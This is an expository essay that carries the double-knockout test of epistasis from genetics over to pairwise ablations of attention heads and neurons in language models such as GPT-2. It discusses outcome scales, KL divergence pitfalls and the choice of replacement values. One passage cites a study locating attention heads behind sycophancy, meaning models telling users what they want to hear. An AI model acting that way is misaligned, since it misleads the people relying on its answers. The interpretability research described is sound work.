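# Epistasis as a Causal Test of Interaction Between Components of a Neural Network

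## What epistasis means in genetics and how the idea carries over to networks

In genetics, epistasis is an interaction between genes in which the effect of changing one gene depends on the state of another. The standard test is a double-knockout experiment. A geneticist grows four strains of an organism such as yeast: the unaltered wild type, a mutant without gene A, a mutant without gene B, and a double mutant without either. The geneticist measures the same trait in all four, often growth rate, and compares the double mutant with what the single mutants' results predict. If losing A reduces the growth rate by 10% and losing B reduces it by 20%, the expected reduction for the double mutant is 30% if the effects simply add. A much larger reduction, such as 80%, or a smaller one, such as 20%, means that the genes interact.

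The same experiment works on a trained neural network. Researchers switch off two parts separately, then together, and compare the damage. Geneticists have argued for more than a century about how to interpret such results, and some of what they learned also applies to networks, including that "epistasis" has two meanings.

### Masking and departure from a sum

The older meaning of epistasis comes from the genetics of mouse coat color. In *Facts limiting the Theory of Heredity*, Bateson (1907) described a gray mouse as carrying determiners for both gray and black, a black mouse as lacking the one for gray, and a chocolate mouse as lacking both. Gray hides black, but the two are not alternative versions of one gene, so the existing word "dominance" did not fit. Bateson proposed "epistatic" for a character like gray, which has to be removed before the "hypostatic" character it hides can appear.

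Masking of this kind changes breeding ratios. Suppose two mice that mate each carry one working and one defective copy of each of two coat-colour genes, agouti and extension. If the genes had separate visible effects, the offspring would have four coat types in a 9:3:3:1 ratio. Breeders instead see three types in a 9:3:4 ratio, because a mouse with no working copy of extension has the same yellow coat whichever copies of agouti it carries.

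In 1918 the statistician R. A. Fisher used a variant of the word, "epistacy", in a broader sense, as Phillips (1998) recounts in *The Language of Gene Interaction*. Fisher wanted to explain how discrete genes could produce continuous traits such as height. He used the word for the difference between a trait's value and the sum of the separate genes' effects. Masking is one of many ways a trait can depart from that sum. Fisher's quantity also depends on the population, because he defined the effect of a gene variant as its average over all the genetic backgrounds in which it occurs. That average changes as other variants become more or less common. Geneticists now often call the mechanism functional epistasis and the population quantity statistical epistasis, the terms that *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* uses.

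The two can come apart badly. Take an organism with one copy of each gene, and two genes that can do each other's work, so that the trait drops by an amount $D$ only when both are defective. Let a fraction $p$ of the population have a defective A, and the same fraction, independently, a defective B. Write $x_A = 1$ for a defective A and 0 otherwise, and likewise for B. The drop is then $D x_A x_B$, which one can rewrite as

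$$D x_A x_B = D\left[p^2 + p(x_A - p) + p(x_B - p) + (x_A - p)(x_B - p)\right].$$

The two middle terms each depend on a single gene, so they are the additive part. Together they have variance $2D^2p^3(1-p)$. The last term is the interaction, with variance $D^2p^2(1-p)^2$. The additive share of the total variance is therefore $2p/(1+p)$, which is 95% when 90% of copies are defective, 67% when 50% are, and about 10% when 5% are. The genes work the same way in all three populations, but where a defective B is common, losing A nearly always hurts, so A appears to have an effect of its own. *Beneath the surface of the sum*, an essay on genetic interactions, reports the same pattern for organisms with two copies of each gene. An additive model captures 80% of a purely multiplicative interaction when the variants have a frequency of 50%, and 17% when they have a frequency of 5%.

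This largely explains why biologists find interacting genes wherever they do knockouts, yet find mostly additive genetic variance in populations. In *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008) found that additive variance typically makes up more than half of a population's genetic variance, and often nearly all of it. Across 86 human traits, the average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins, the two-to-one ratio expected from additive effects. They also calculated how much of the variance would appear additive if genes did interact. For two duplicate genes, where a single working copy of either is enough, the additive share was 27% when every variant had a frequency of one half. It rose to 75% under a more realistic distribution, in which most variants are either rare or nearly universal.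 In the simulations of *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, interactions generated almost half of the variation in total genetic value, but epistatic variance was 5%.

Mackay and Moore (2014), in *Why epistasis is important for tackling complex human disease genetics*, state the moral compactly: epistatic variance depends on allele frequencies, and epistatic gene action does not. (They add that rarity makes the variance look additive. For their own example, a disease that strikes only people with two copies of both risk variants, the calculation above gives the reverse.)

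A network test follows the knockout tradition rather than Fisher's. Both measure how far a combined effect departs from the sum of the separate effects, but the network test measures effects from one fixed starting point. *Survival of the Curviest* gives a version of this for organisms. It adds the changes that two single substitutions produce in a reference genotype, then divides the sum by the change that both produce together. A ratio of one means that the effects add. In a network, the reference is the intact model, and the result holds for that model. Starting from a different model, such as one that has already lost a third component, could give a different result.

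### Synthetic lethality and suppression

Synthetic lethality is an extreme result of a double knockout, in which an organism survives the loss of either gene alone but dies from the loss of both. Zhang (2017), in *Epistasis Analysis Goes Genome-Wide*, gives the simplest explanation, that the two genes have similar functions and each can compensate for the loss of the other. Cancer medicine uses one such case. Cells with defective BRCA genes survive, as do cells in which a drug blocks the repair enzyme PARP, but cells with both defects tend to die. The drug can therefore kill BRCA-deficient tumours while sparing most healthy tissue.

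Suppression is the opposite case, in which a second defect repairs some of the harm done by the first. The bacterial virus T4 needs both tail fibres and base plates. A mutant that makes a tenth of the usual number of tail fibres yields few infective particles, because there are too few fibres for all the base plates. A second mutation that cuts base plates to a tenth as well can restore the balance, and infective particles appear again, even though the two single mutants would suggest that the double mutant should do worse than either.

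### From genes to components

The parts of the experiment carry over one by one.

| Double knockout in an organism | Double ablation in a network |
|---|---|
| Gene | Component: any part of the network that researchers can perturb separately |
| Knockout | Ablation: replacing a component's output or weights with a neutral or substitute value |
| Phenotype, such as growth rate | Outcome, such as the score of the right answer |
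| Wild type | Intact model |
| Conditions in which the strains grow | Inputs on which the model runs |

Most of the relevant networks are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For every token position it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which is made up of many neurons and processes each position separately. Heads and MLP layers read from the residual stream and add their results back into it. A component can be a head, an MLP layer, a neuron, a single row of weights, or a learned feature, which is a pattern of activity that an analysis method has identified as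 a unit.

The effects of ablations are often not additive, even though every component adds its output to one running sum. A later head takes an earlier head's output as part of its input and responds to it nonlinearly, so removing the earlier head changes what the later one contributes.

The standard test case for attention heads is a small grammar problem called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". To do this, the model has to detect that John occurs twice and produce the other name. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, can do this task, and its 12 layers of 12 heads each are few enough for researchers to analyze in detail. They usually measure its performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus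 its score for "John" before the model converts scores to probabilities.

### The quantity E

Let $M_0$ be the outcome for the intact model, on a scale where higher is better, and let $M_A$, $M_B$ and $M_{AB}$ be the outcomes with A, B or both ablated. The damage from an ablation is the drop it causes, so $d_A = M_0 - M_A$, and likewise for $d_B$ and $d_{AB}$. Epistasis is the joint damage minus the sum of the single damages:

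$$E = d_{AB} - d_A - d_B.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intact model has a logit difference of 3.0 on the IOI task. The difference falls to 2.6 without head A, 2.5 without head B, and 1.0 without both. The damages are 0.4, 0.5 and 2.0, and $E = 1.1$. The pair is super-additive because removing both heads does more damage than the sum of the separate damages, as one would expect if each head were a backup for the other. If the difference had been 2.4 without both, the joint damage would have been 0.6 and $E$ would have been −0.3. This sub-additive result would fit serial dependence, in which one head's contribution depends on the other head working.

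Another way to write the definition is $E = (d_{AB} - d_A) - d_B$. The term in brackets is the damage from removing B when A is already gone, and $d_B$ is the damage from removing B when A is in place. So $E$ measures how much the importance of B changes when A is removed. Swapping A and B gives the same number, so $E$ alone does not show which of the two depends on the other.

The sign of $E$ can be the opposite of what geneticists expect. Geneticists who study fitness usually write epistasis as $W_{AB} - W_A W_B$, where $W$ is a mutant's fitness relative to the wild type. Zhang points out that synthetic lethality is negative in this convention, because the double mutant's fitness is zero and the product of the single mutants' fitnesses is positive. $E$ is positive for the same pair. For example, if each single mutant has a fitness of 0.9 and the double mutant dies, the fitness formula gives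 −0.81. The corresponding damages are 0.1, 0.1 and 1, so $E$ is 0.8.

The small mismatch between 0.81 and 0.8 arises because the fitness formula expects effects to multiply, while $E$ expects them to add. Substituting $d = 1 - W$ gives

$$W_{AB} - W_A W_B = -(E + d_A d_B).$$

When the single damages are small, the correction $d_A d_B$ is tiny, and the two formulas disagree only in sign. When the damages are large, the correction can determine whether a pair counts as interacting, so the choice between adding and multiplying needs a reason.

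### Why the test is causal, and what is easier in a network

In an ablation experiment, the experimenter decides which components are on. Neither the input nor the rest of the model affects whether head A is on or off in a given run, so when the outcome changes between two runs on the same inputs, the ablation caused the change.

Population geneticists can seldom do that. Zhang describes genomeDCA, a method that looks for variants that occur together across thousands of genomes more often than expected by chance. In 3,156 genomes of the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, it found over 5,000 apparent interactions. More than three quarters were between sites in three genes that confer resistance to antibiotics, where real interactions are plausible. But two variants can also occur together because they sit close to each other on the chromosome, or because the population consists of separate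 lineages, and the method has to account for both. *Beneath the surface of the sum* describes a 2014 study that reported many interactions affecting human gene expression, but which its authors later retracted after others traced most of the signal to unmeasured causal variants nearby and an inflated test statistic.

Networks allow unusually good control over the causal version of the experiment. Two yeast strains are never quite identical apart from the deleted gene, whereas a researcher can copy a model exactly, run every copy on the same sentences, and restore any component afterwards. An organism can also adjust to a missing gene throughout its development, while ablating part of a network leaves the other weights unchanged, so any compensation has to happen within a single run, through mechanisms the network already had.

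Researchers can also test any pair of components in a neural network. Many genes are essential, so deleting one kills the organism and leaves no double mutant to grow, and geneticists must weaken such genes instead. A language model that has lost its most important head still produces an output that can be scored, however poor it is. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore 10,296 pairs of heads, few enough to test them all with modest computing resources. The yeast map that Zhang describes covers nearly every pairing of about 6,000 genes, roughly 18 million pairs, and each pair required a living strain.

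A deleted gene makes no product, but when a network component is ablated, later layers still need a value in place of its output. The result can depend on which value the experimenter supplies.

### Forerunners

Biologists who work with digital organisms were running this experiment on computer code in the 1990s. A digital organism is a short program that copies itself, mutates and competes with other programs for processor time. Adami, Qian and colleagues (2018), in *Information content of colored motifs in complex networks*, knocked out instructions in such programs singly and in pairs, building on work that Richard Lenski and others had published in 1999. They did not delete an instruction, which would have shortened the program and might have caused harm for that reason alone. They overwrote it with an inert instruction of the same length. The outcome was the rate at which the program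 produced offspring, and their measure was

$$\epsilon_{ij} = \ln\frac{w_{ij}\,w_0}{w_i\,w_j},$$

where $w_0$ is the fitness of the unaltered program. If one takes the logarithm of fitness as the outcome, this is exactly $-E$.

They counted a pair as interacting only if $\epsilon$ was above 2 or below −2, meaning that the double mutant's fitness was more than about seven times what the single mutants predicted, or less than about 14% of it. By that standard, the ancestral program of 50 instructions had no interacting pairs, while its last descendant had 610. Redundant instructions gave super-additive damage, but most interactions in these programs are sub-additive, because a second knockout in a block of code that has already failed does almost no further harm. Clusters of interacting instructions therefore often correspond to a functional block. Researchers who map circuits in language models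 would like to identify functional groups of components in a similar way.

Double ablations in real nervous systems are even older, but few have been done. *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons, can still crawl backwards after an experimenter destroys either the neuron class AVA or the class AVD, but not after losing both. Towlson and Barabási (2019), in *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, cite this result and try to predict every such pair from the worm's wiring diagram. They removed each of the 38,781 possible pairs of 279 neurons on a computer and calculated how many muscles the touch-sensing neurons could still control independently, compared with 89 in the intact diagram.

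Removing both neurons lowered the number of controllable muscles for 5,428 pairs, but nearly all of these pairs contained a neuron whose removal alone would have lowered it. In only 57 pairs did removing both neurons lower the number when removing either one alone did not. VA09 and VA10 show how this can happen. Two muscles near the tail receive input from four neurons, which between them probably carry three independent signals. Removing VA09 or VA10 leaves at least two signals for the two muscles. Removing both probably leaves only one, so control of one muscle is lost. The damage is zero for each single removal and one muscle for the joint removal, so $E = 1$. These are predictions from a wiring diagram, not measurements on worms, and the scarcity of such pairs may reflect the chosen outcome as much as the animal. A worm could lose speed or coordination without losing control of any muscle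 in this sense.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) is the earliest of these studies to ablate pairs of units in a trained artificial network. The network had 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, and it classified handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. They ablated a unit by setting all its incoming weights to zero, which amounted to removing it because the network had no bias terms. The effects of single ablations ranged from slight (removing unit 6 lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points) to severe (removing unit 12 lowered it by 44.5).

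They then ablated pairs of units in the first hidden layer and looked for joint damage above the sum, which they took as a sign that two units represented the same thing. They found one pair for which more than half of the images of the digit 6 were misclassified only when both units were missing. Another result fits this interpretation less well. Removing unit 5 improved accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.14 points, and removing unit 10 improved it by 0.45. Removing both improved it by 5.16, more than the sum of 3.59. An improvement counts as negative damage, so $E = -5.16 + 3.14 + 0.45 = -1.57$ points. The pair is therefore sub-additive for that digit, even though neither unit was helping to classify it. Meyes and colleagues discuss the pairs with striking effects but don't give the distribution of $E$ over all 190 pairs, so we know that interactions of both signs occur in a small classifier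 but not how common they are.

Few later papers on neural networks use the word "epistasis", so searching for it alone will miss nearly all of them. Most call the same quantity an interaction effect, a cross-interaction or non-additivity. Some use "synergy" and "redundancy", which risks confusion because information theory already uses those words for quantities computed from recorded activity without ablating anything.

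## Choosing the outcome and the scale on which effects should add

Two components may interact under one rule for how independent effects should combine but not under another. Independent effects should add under $E$ and multiply under the usual fitness formula in genetics, and geneticists have used other rules as well.

### Four expectations for independent effects

*Defining genetic interaction* (Mani, St. Onge and colleagues, 2008) compared the four expectations that geneticists had been using. In the formulas below, $W$ is a mutant's growth rate relative to the wild type.

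| Expectation | Predicted $W_{AB}$ | If $W_A = 0.9$, $W_B = 0.8$ | If $W_A = W_B = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | $W_A + W_B - 1$ | 0.70 | 0 |
| Logarithmic | $\log_2[(2^{W_A}-1)(2^{W_B}-1)+1]$ | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Multiplicative | $W_A W_B$ | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Minimum | $\min(W_A, W_B)$ | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The minimum rule suits a cell whose slowest process sets its growth rate, so that a milder defect elsewhere makes no difference. The other three rules all multiply the single mutants' fitnesses but use different measures of fitness. In the time a wild-type population takes to double, a strain with relative growth rate $W$ grows by a factor of $2^W$. Its fitness could be the growth rate $W$, its final population relative to the wild type's, $2^W/2$, or the number of new cells per original cell, $2^W - 1$. Multiplying the single mutants' values and converting the product back to a growth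 rate gives the multiplicative, additive and logarithmic formulas respectively. Choosing an expectation is therefore largely the same decision as choosing a scale. A researcher who expects effects to multiply can take the logarithm of the outcome and then use $E$ unchanged.

To choose among the four, Mani and colleagues reasoned that two genes picked at random rarely share a specific function, so most pairs should show no interaction under a good expectation. By that standard, multiplication works best for yeast growth. Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim (2025), in *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models*, tested the multiplicative expectation on a collection of more than 20 million yeast strains. Among pairs whose fitter single mutant grew at 72% of the normal rate, the multiplicative prediction had a median error of 0.8 percentage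 points. The additive prediction was 9.8 points too low and the minimum prediction 16.8 points too high.

The choice has large consequences. Mani and colleagues compared 63 weak interactions reported by one yeast screen with a second study's growth data for the same pairs. The growth data confirmed 53 of them under the minimum expectation but only 21 under the multiplicative one.

In *Predicting genetic interactions from Boolean models of biological networks*, Calzone, Barillot and Zinovyev (2015) simulated every single and double mutant in three Boolean models, in which each gene is either on or off and logical rules determine which genes switch next. They recorded how often each mutant reached a given fate, such as cell death, relative to the wild type. For each fate, they calculated all four predictions for the double mutants and kept the formula whose predictions correlated best with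 the results. The logarithmic formula was best or nearly best in most simulations, but the best formula could change with the fate and the starting conditions. Correlation is a lenient criterion, because predictions that are all too high by the same amount correlate just as well. Their additive formula, $W_A + W_B$, omits the −1, so it predicts 2 for a pair of harmless mutations when the right answer is 1. They corrected for such bias afterwards by fitting a slope.

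In the cell-fate model, the measured interactions also depended on the choice of outcome. Two interaction maps for different fates resembled each other less than two maps for the same fate with different starting conditions.

### Five outcomes from the same four runs

Suppose a language model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8. Ablating either A or B alone halves this to 0.4, and ablating both leaves 0.2. On the probability scale, the damages are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, so $E = -0.2$ and the pair looks sub-additive. On the log scale, each ablation alone lowers the log probability by $\ln 2$ and the two together lower it by $\ln 4$, which is the sum, so $E = 0$.

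If there is only one wrong answer, which takes the rest of the probability, the same runs also determine the other usual outcomes.

| Outcome | Intact | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Probability | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Log-probability | −0.22 | −0.92 | −0.92 | −1.61 | 0 |
| Logit difference | 1.39 | −0.41 | −0.41 | −1.39 | −0.81 |
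| KL divergence from intact | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.83 | +0.16 |

The pair is sub-additive, additive or super-additive depending on the row. The interaction sizes cannot be compared across rows because they are in different units, but their signs still conflict.

Accuracy records only whether the model ranked the right answer first. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that replace a component's activity, recommends continuous outcomes for exploratory work because discrete ones round off each result. Probability is continuous, but it is far from linear in the model's internal scores. According to the guide, a component that adds 2 to an answer's score can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

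Effects on log-probability add when each ablation multiplies the probability by a fixed factor. Negative log-probability is also the loss that language models are trained to minimise. However, log-probability compresses differences near certainty. As *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out, going from 99% to 99.9999% changes the log-probability by only 0.01 nats (units of natural logarithm). The log-odds, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, change by 9.2. With two possible answers, the log-odds equal the logit difference.

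The logit difference is the strongest candidate for the default outcome. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives two reasons: it is unaffected by components that raise the logits of the right and wrong answers equally, and it is linear in the residual stream. The linearity is only approximate, because a normalisation step comes between the stream and the logits. If two heads affect the output only by writing to it directly, their effects on the logit difference should therefore roughly add.

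The mathematics of curvature makes this more precise. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derived a formula for the interaction between a component and everything that bypasses it. The same algebra applies to two heads in one layer, neither of which feeds the other. If removing them changes the residual stream by $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$, and the outcome is a smooth function of the stream, then

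$$E = -\,\delta_A^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B,$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of the outcome's second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs. A function that is linear there has no second derivatives, so $E$ is zero. Using probability as the outcome adds the curvature of the final conversion from scores to probabilities. The logit difference leaves that out and keeps the curvature of the later layers, where components actually affect one another.

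The geneticists' criterion also supports this choice, at least on the IOI task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing eleven heads together, which earlier work had identified as main and backup name-movers, lowered the margin between the two names by 1.30, while the drops from removing each head alone summed to 0.67. For a random set of the same size, the effects were approximately additive, as they should be for unrelated components.

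### Why KL divergence is a poor fit for an additive test

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the ablated model's whole distribution over next tokens has moved from the intact model's. It needs no designated right answer, so it is useful for open-ended text. But it is zero for the intact model and can never be negative, so any ablation that changes the distribution counts as damage, even one that improves the answer.

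It also grows with the square of a small change, as Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, explain. Suppose that removing A shifts the logit difference by a small amount $a$, removing B shifts it by $b$, and removing both shifts it by exactly $a + b$. With KL divergence as the damage, and a constant $k$,

$$E \approx k(a+b)^2 - ka^2 - kb^2 = 2kab.$$

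The pair is super-additive if the two shifts have the same direction and sub-additive if they have opposite directions, even though neither component affects what the other does. Two equal shifts in the same direction give a joint divergence of twice the sum of their separate divergences, and ten such shifts give ten times the sum.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of attention heads behind sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), divided the KL divergence from ablating ten heads together by the sum of the divergences from ablating each one alone. The ratio was 0.96 for one kind of sycophancy and between 1.27 and 1.48 for two others. The study interpreted the higher ratios as a sign of dependencies between heads, but independent heads that push the output in partly the same direction could also produce them.

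Numerical error is also a problem. Yang and colleagues found that rounding errors in the software library PyTorch affected 19–59% of the scores for connections in GPT-2 circuits. These errors are worst when two distributions are nearly equal, as they are after a weak ablation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also reports infinite divergences for the small model Pythia-160M, because some token probabilities were rounded down to zero.

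### Floors and ceilings

When an outcome has a limited range, components that don't interact can show epistasis of either sign. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever its logit difference is above zero, and the intact difference is 3. If A and B each contribute 2, the model still answers correctly after losing either one (the difference is 1) but not after losing both (−1). $E$ on accuracy is then $+1$, which looks like backup. If each contributes 4, losing either one causes an error, and $E$ on accuracy is $-1$, which looks like serial dependence. In both cases $E$ on the logit difference is zero.

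A floor can also hide interactions. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports that GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on simple arithmetic and 99.5% on copying a repeated sequence of words. Accuracy of 0.0% cannot fall, so unless some ablation raises it, $E$ is zero for every pair, even if the components interact. Near the ceiling, the model can lose a lot of confidence without changing its first choice. The mean log-probability on the copying task was −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 44% for the right word. Ablating each of the five heads with the largest effects lowered the log-probability by 0.41 nats on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. Huang ablated heads one at a time, so these results show what accuracy can miss but not how many false interactions between pairs it would produce.

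Some of the interactions that Meyes and colleagues found in their digit classifier, which they scored by accuracy, could be of this kind. Mani and colleagues' yeast data are a clearer case. In 35 pairs, the single mutants' growth rates summed to less than 1, so the additive rule predicted negative growth for the double mutant. All 35 double mutants grew, so the additive rule classified every one as less harmed than expected. The multiplicative rule classified only 8 of them that way.

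The logit difference has no lower bound, but it tends towards zero when a model has lost all information about the answer, so large drops often can't add in full. It can also fall below zero. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit with outputs from unrelated prompts, the difference fell by about 4.7, compared with 3.68 when they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads.

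### Is removable epistasis an artefact?

If an interaction disappears on the log scale, one might argue that it was never real. For example, a gene variant that makes everyone 1% taller adds more centimetres to men than to women, because men are taller on average. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) found a significant interaction between genetic scores and sex for height in centimetres ($p = 2 \times 10^{-29}$), but it was not significant on the log scale ($p = 0.09$). Across 32 traits they found 188 such interactions, of which 23% disappeared on the log scale and 46% under some power transformation.

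Geneticists distinguish two sources of non-additivity. *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* describes global epistasis, in which the effects of mutations add on a hidden scale but the measured trait is a nonlinear function of their sum. Specific epistasis belongs to particular combinations of mutations. Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, showed how to separate the two given enough combinations. They plotted each measured trait value against the value predicted by adding the average effects of its mutations. Global epistasis makes the points follow a common curve, and specific epistasis scatters individual points around it. Fitting the curve and transforming the data to make it straight leaves the specific epistasis. The relationship was curved in five of the seven biological data sets they examined, but significant interactions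 among three or more mutations remained in all seven.

The same plot works for a network, with joint damage plotted against the sum of single damages for many pairs of components. Network researchers also know the last nonlinear step exactly and can avoid it by using logits. However, there is no unique way to separate the curve from specific interactions. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* points out that a flexible enough curve can account for specific interactions, and that enough specific interaction terms can approximate a curve.

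For a single pair, there is an exact limit to what rescaling can do. Let $f$ be any strictly increasing function of the outcome. On the new scale,

$$E_f = \left[f(M_B) - f(M_{AB})\right] - \left[f(M_0) - f(M_A)\right].$$

The first bracket is the damage from removing A when B is already gone, and the second is the damage from removing A when B is in place. An increasing rescaling can change the size of either bracket but not its sign. If each ablation does harm whether or not the other component is present, some choice of $f$ makes the brackets equal and $E$ zero. If removing A does harm with B present and helps with B gone, $E$ is negative on every scale. For example, let the logit difference be 3.0 in the intact model, 2.0 without A, 0.5 without B and 1.0 without both. Removing A lowers the logit difference by 1.0 in the intact model and raises it by 0.5 when B is missing, so no increasing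 rescaling can make the pair additive. With a perfect backup, where removing A does nothing while B is present but does harm once B is gone, $E$ is positive on every scale.

Geneticists call it sign epistasis when one mutation reverses the direction of another's effect, and magnitude epistasis when it changes only the size. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) notes that a readout with a peak can produce sign epistasis from additive effects, because a change that helps below the peak does harm beyond it. KL divergence has this property because it is best at the intact model and gets worse when the logit difference moves in either direction. If removing A raises the logit difference by 1 and removing B lowers it by 1, each ablation alone increases KL divergence, but the second appears to repair the damage from the first. A sign reversal in KL divergence is therefore weak evidence of a specific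 interaction.

So the objection is right about many individual pairs, but that doesn't justify rescaling until $E$ vanishes. *Estimating directional epistasis* calls such ad hoc transformations poor practice, since scales have meanings. For an engineer who wants to know whether removing two heads will push the error rate above 5%, an interaction on the error-rate scale is real, though it is poor evidence that the two heads have a special relationship.

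### How interaction strength grows with single effects

Components that matter more tend to have larger values of $E$, so researchers often normalise it. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) uses $|E|/(|d_A| + |d_B|)$ for pairs of a head and an MLP layer in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This treats interactions as comparable if they are the same fraction of the summed sizes of the damages from ablating each component alone.

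Yeast doesn't follow that proportion. Velenich and Gore (2013), in *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with the mutational effects*, analysed about 5.4 million double knockouts, using the base-2 logarithm of growth rate as the outcome. They grouped pairs by the sizes of their single effects and measured the spread of $E$ in each group. When both single effects doubled, the spread grew by a factor of only about $\sqrt{2}$. For two knockouts that each cut growth by 5%, each single damage is 0.074 and the standard deviation of $E$ is 0.076. For two that each cut it by 40%, each damage is 0.737 and the standard deviation is 0.241. Dividing the standard deviation by the summed damages gives typical normalised scores of 0.51 for the weak pairs and 0.16 for the strong ones, so ranking by this score would favour weak pairs for no biological reason.

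Measurement noise makes this worse. Velenich and Gore built artificial data sets with no interactions and added the measurement error of the real experiments. For pairs that included a harmless knockout, this error alone produced as much spread in $E$ as in the real data. A small denominator magnifies the error, and the ratio is undefined for a perfect backup pair, where both single damages are zero. Taking the absolute value also discards the sign.

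The square-root relation may not hold in networks. The curvature formula suggests a much steeper relation in simple cases. If both ablations shift the residual stream twice as far and the average curvature stays the same, the single damages roughly double and $E$ quadruples. It is safer to measure the relation in the model being studied, by comparing a pair's $E$ with the spread among other pairs with similar single damages. Dividing every $E$ by the intact outcome is harmless because it changes all pairs by the same factor, and it makes tasks with different baselines easier to compare.

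### Fixing the scale in advance

Researchers should choose the outcome and the rule for the expected joint effect before they run any joint ablation, and record their reasons. For a task with a clear right and wrong answer, the default is the logit difference with an additive expectation. Log-probability suits tasks with no single wrong answer to compare. Accuracy and KL divergence can serve as secondary outcomes when the practical question calls for them. Researchers can use the single ablations to check whether the outcome has room to fall further, and a sample of random pairs, separate from the pairs of interest, to check whether most interactions are near zero. If most are not, they should revise the scale using that sample and then keep it fixed.

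The write-up should give all four raw outcomes for each pair, as Mani and colleagues recommended for yeast growth, so that readers can recalculate $E$ under another expectation. It should also give $E$ on one other reasonable scale and state whether either component's effect changes sign when the other is missing. If $E$ changes sign between the two scales, the claim should name the scale, as in "super-additive in log-probability".

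## Choosing how to perturb a component

What an ablation measures depends on the value that replaces the component's output. Suppose an attention head adds a single number to the residual stream (a real head adds a vector). The number is 11 on the prompt under test, 9 on a matched prompt with different names, and 10 on average over a set of IOI prompts. Ablating the head can mean replacing 11 with zero, the average, or the matched prompt's value, which shifts the stream by 11, 1, or 2 units respectively.

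### What to put in place of the output

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero, which shows how the model would behave if the component were pruned. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. In the example, later layers have only received values near 10 from the head, so a zero may disrupt them even if they don't use the head's variation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on a given prompt, and zero ablation removes both.

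Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts, which removes only the deviation from that average. It therefore tests how much the outcome depends on how the output varies across the set. If the set contains only IOI sentences, mean ablation preserves whatever the component does equally on all of them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts this as an advantage because it separates the task from generic grammar processing. However, the average can be a value that no prompt produces. For example, if a head adds +1 for one name and −1 for another, the average of the two is 0, which represents neither name.

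Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, picked at random. The replacement is a value the component really produces, but it carries specific information about the other prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the current prompt, from spoofing, the insertion of false information. Spoofing can make the model treat one prompt as another. It can also give later layers a replaced output that conflicts with their other inputs in ways that did not occur in training.

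Patching from a matched counterfactual prompt reduces that conflict. The two prompts share most of their words and differ in the feature being studied, such as which names appear. The experiment measures how much of the difference between them passes through the component, and it does not detect anything the component does on both prompts. Li and Janson add that the replacement can still carry useful information about the original prompt, because the experimenter built one prompt from the other.

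To estimate how much of the measured damage is spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component's output, a method they call optimal ablation. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so the replacement already deletes everything the component conveyed about it, and any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must be spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods was therefore spoofing. Optimal ablation complicates an epistasis test, however, because the constants that are best for ablating A alone and B alone need not be best for ablating both, and tuning them again for the joint run can only reduce $d_{AB}$, and $E$ with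 it.

Replacements that give similar results in a small ablation can disagree in a large one. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems. The score fell by 40.6 under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between samples of the data. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven points when it removed the components necessary for a prediction. When it kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases under zero ablation and 3% under resampling, partly because zeroing the rest of the network also removes the components that oppose the answer.

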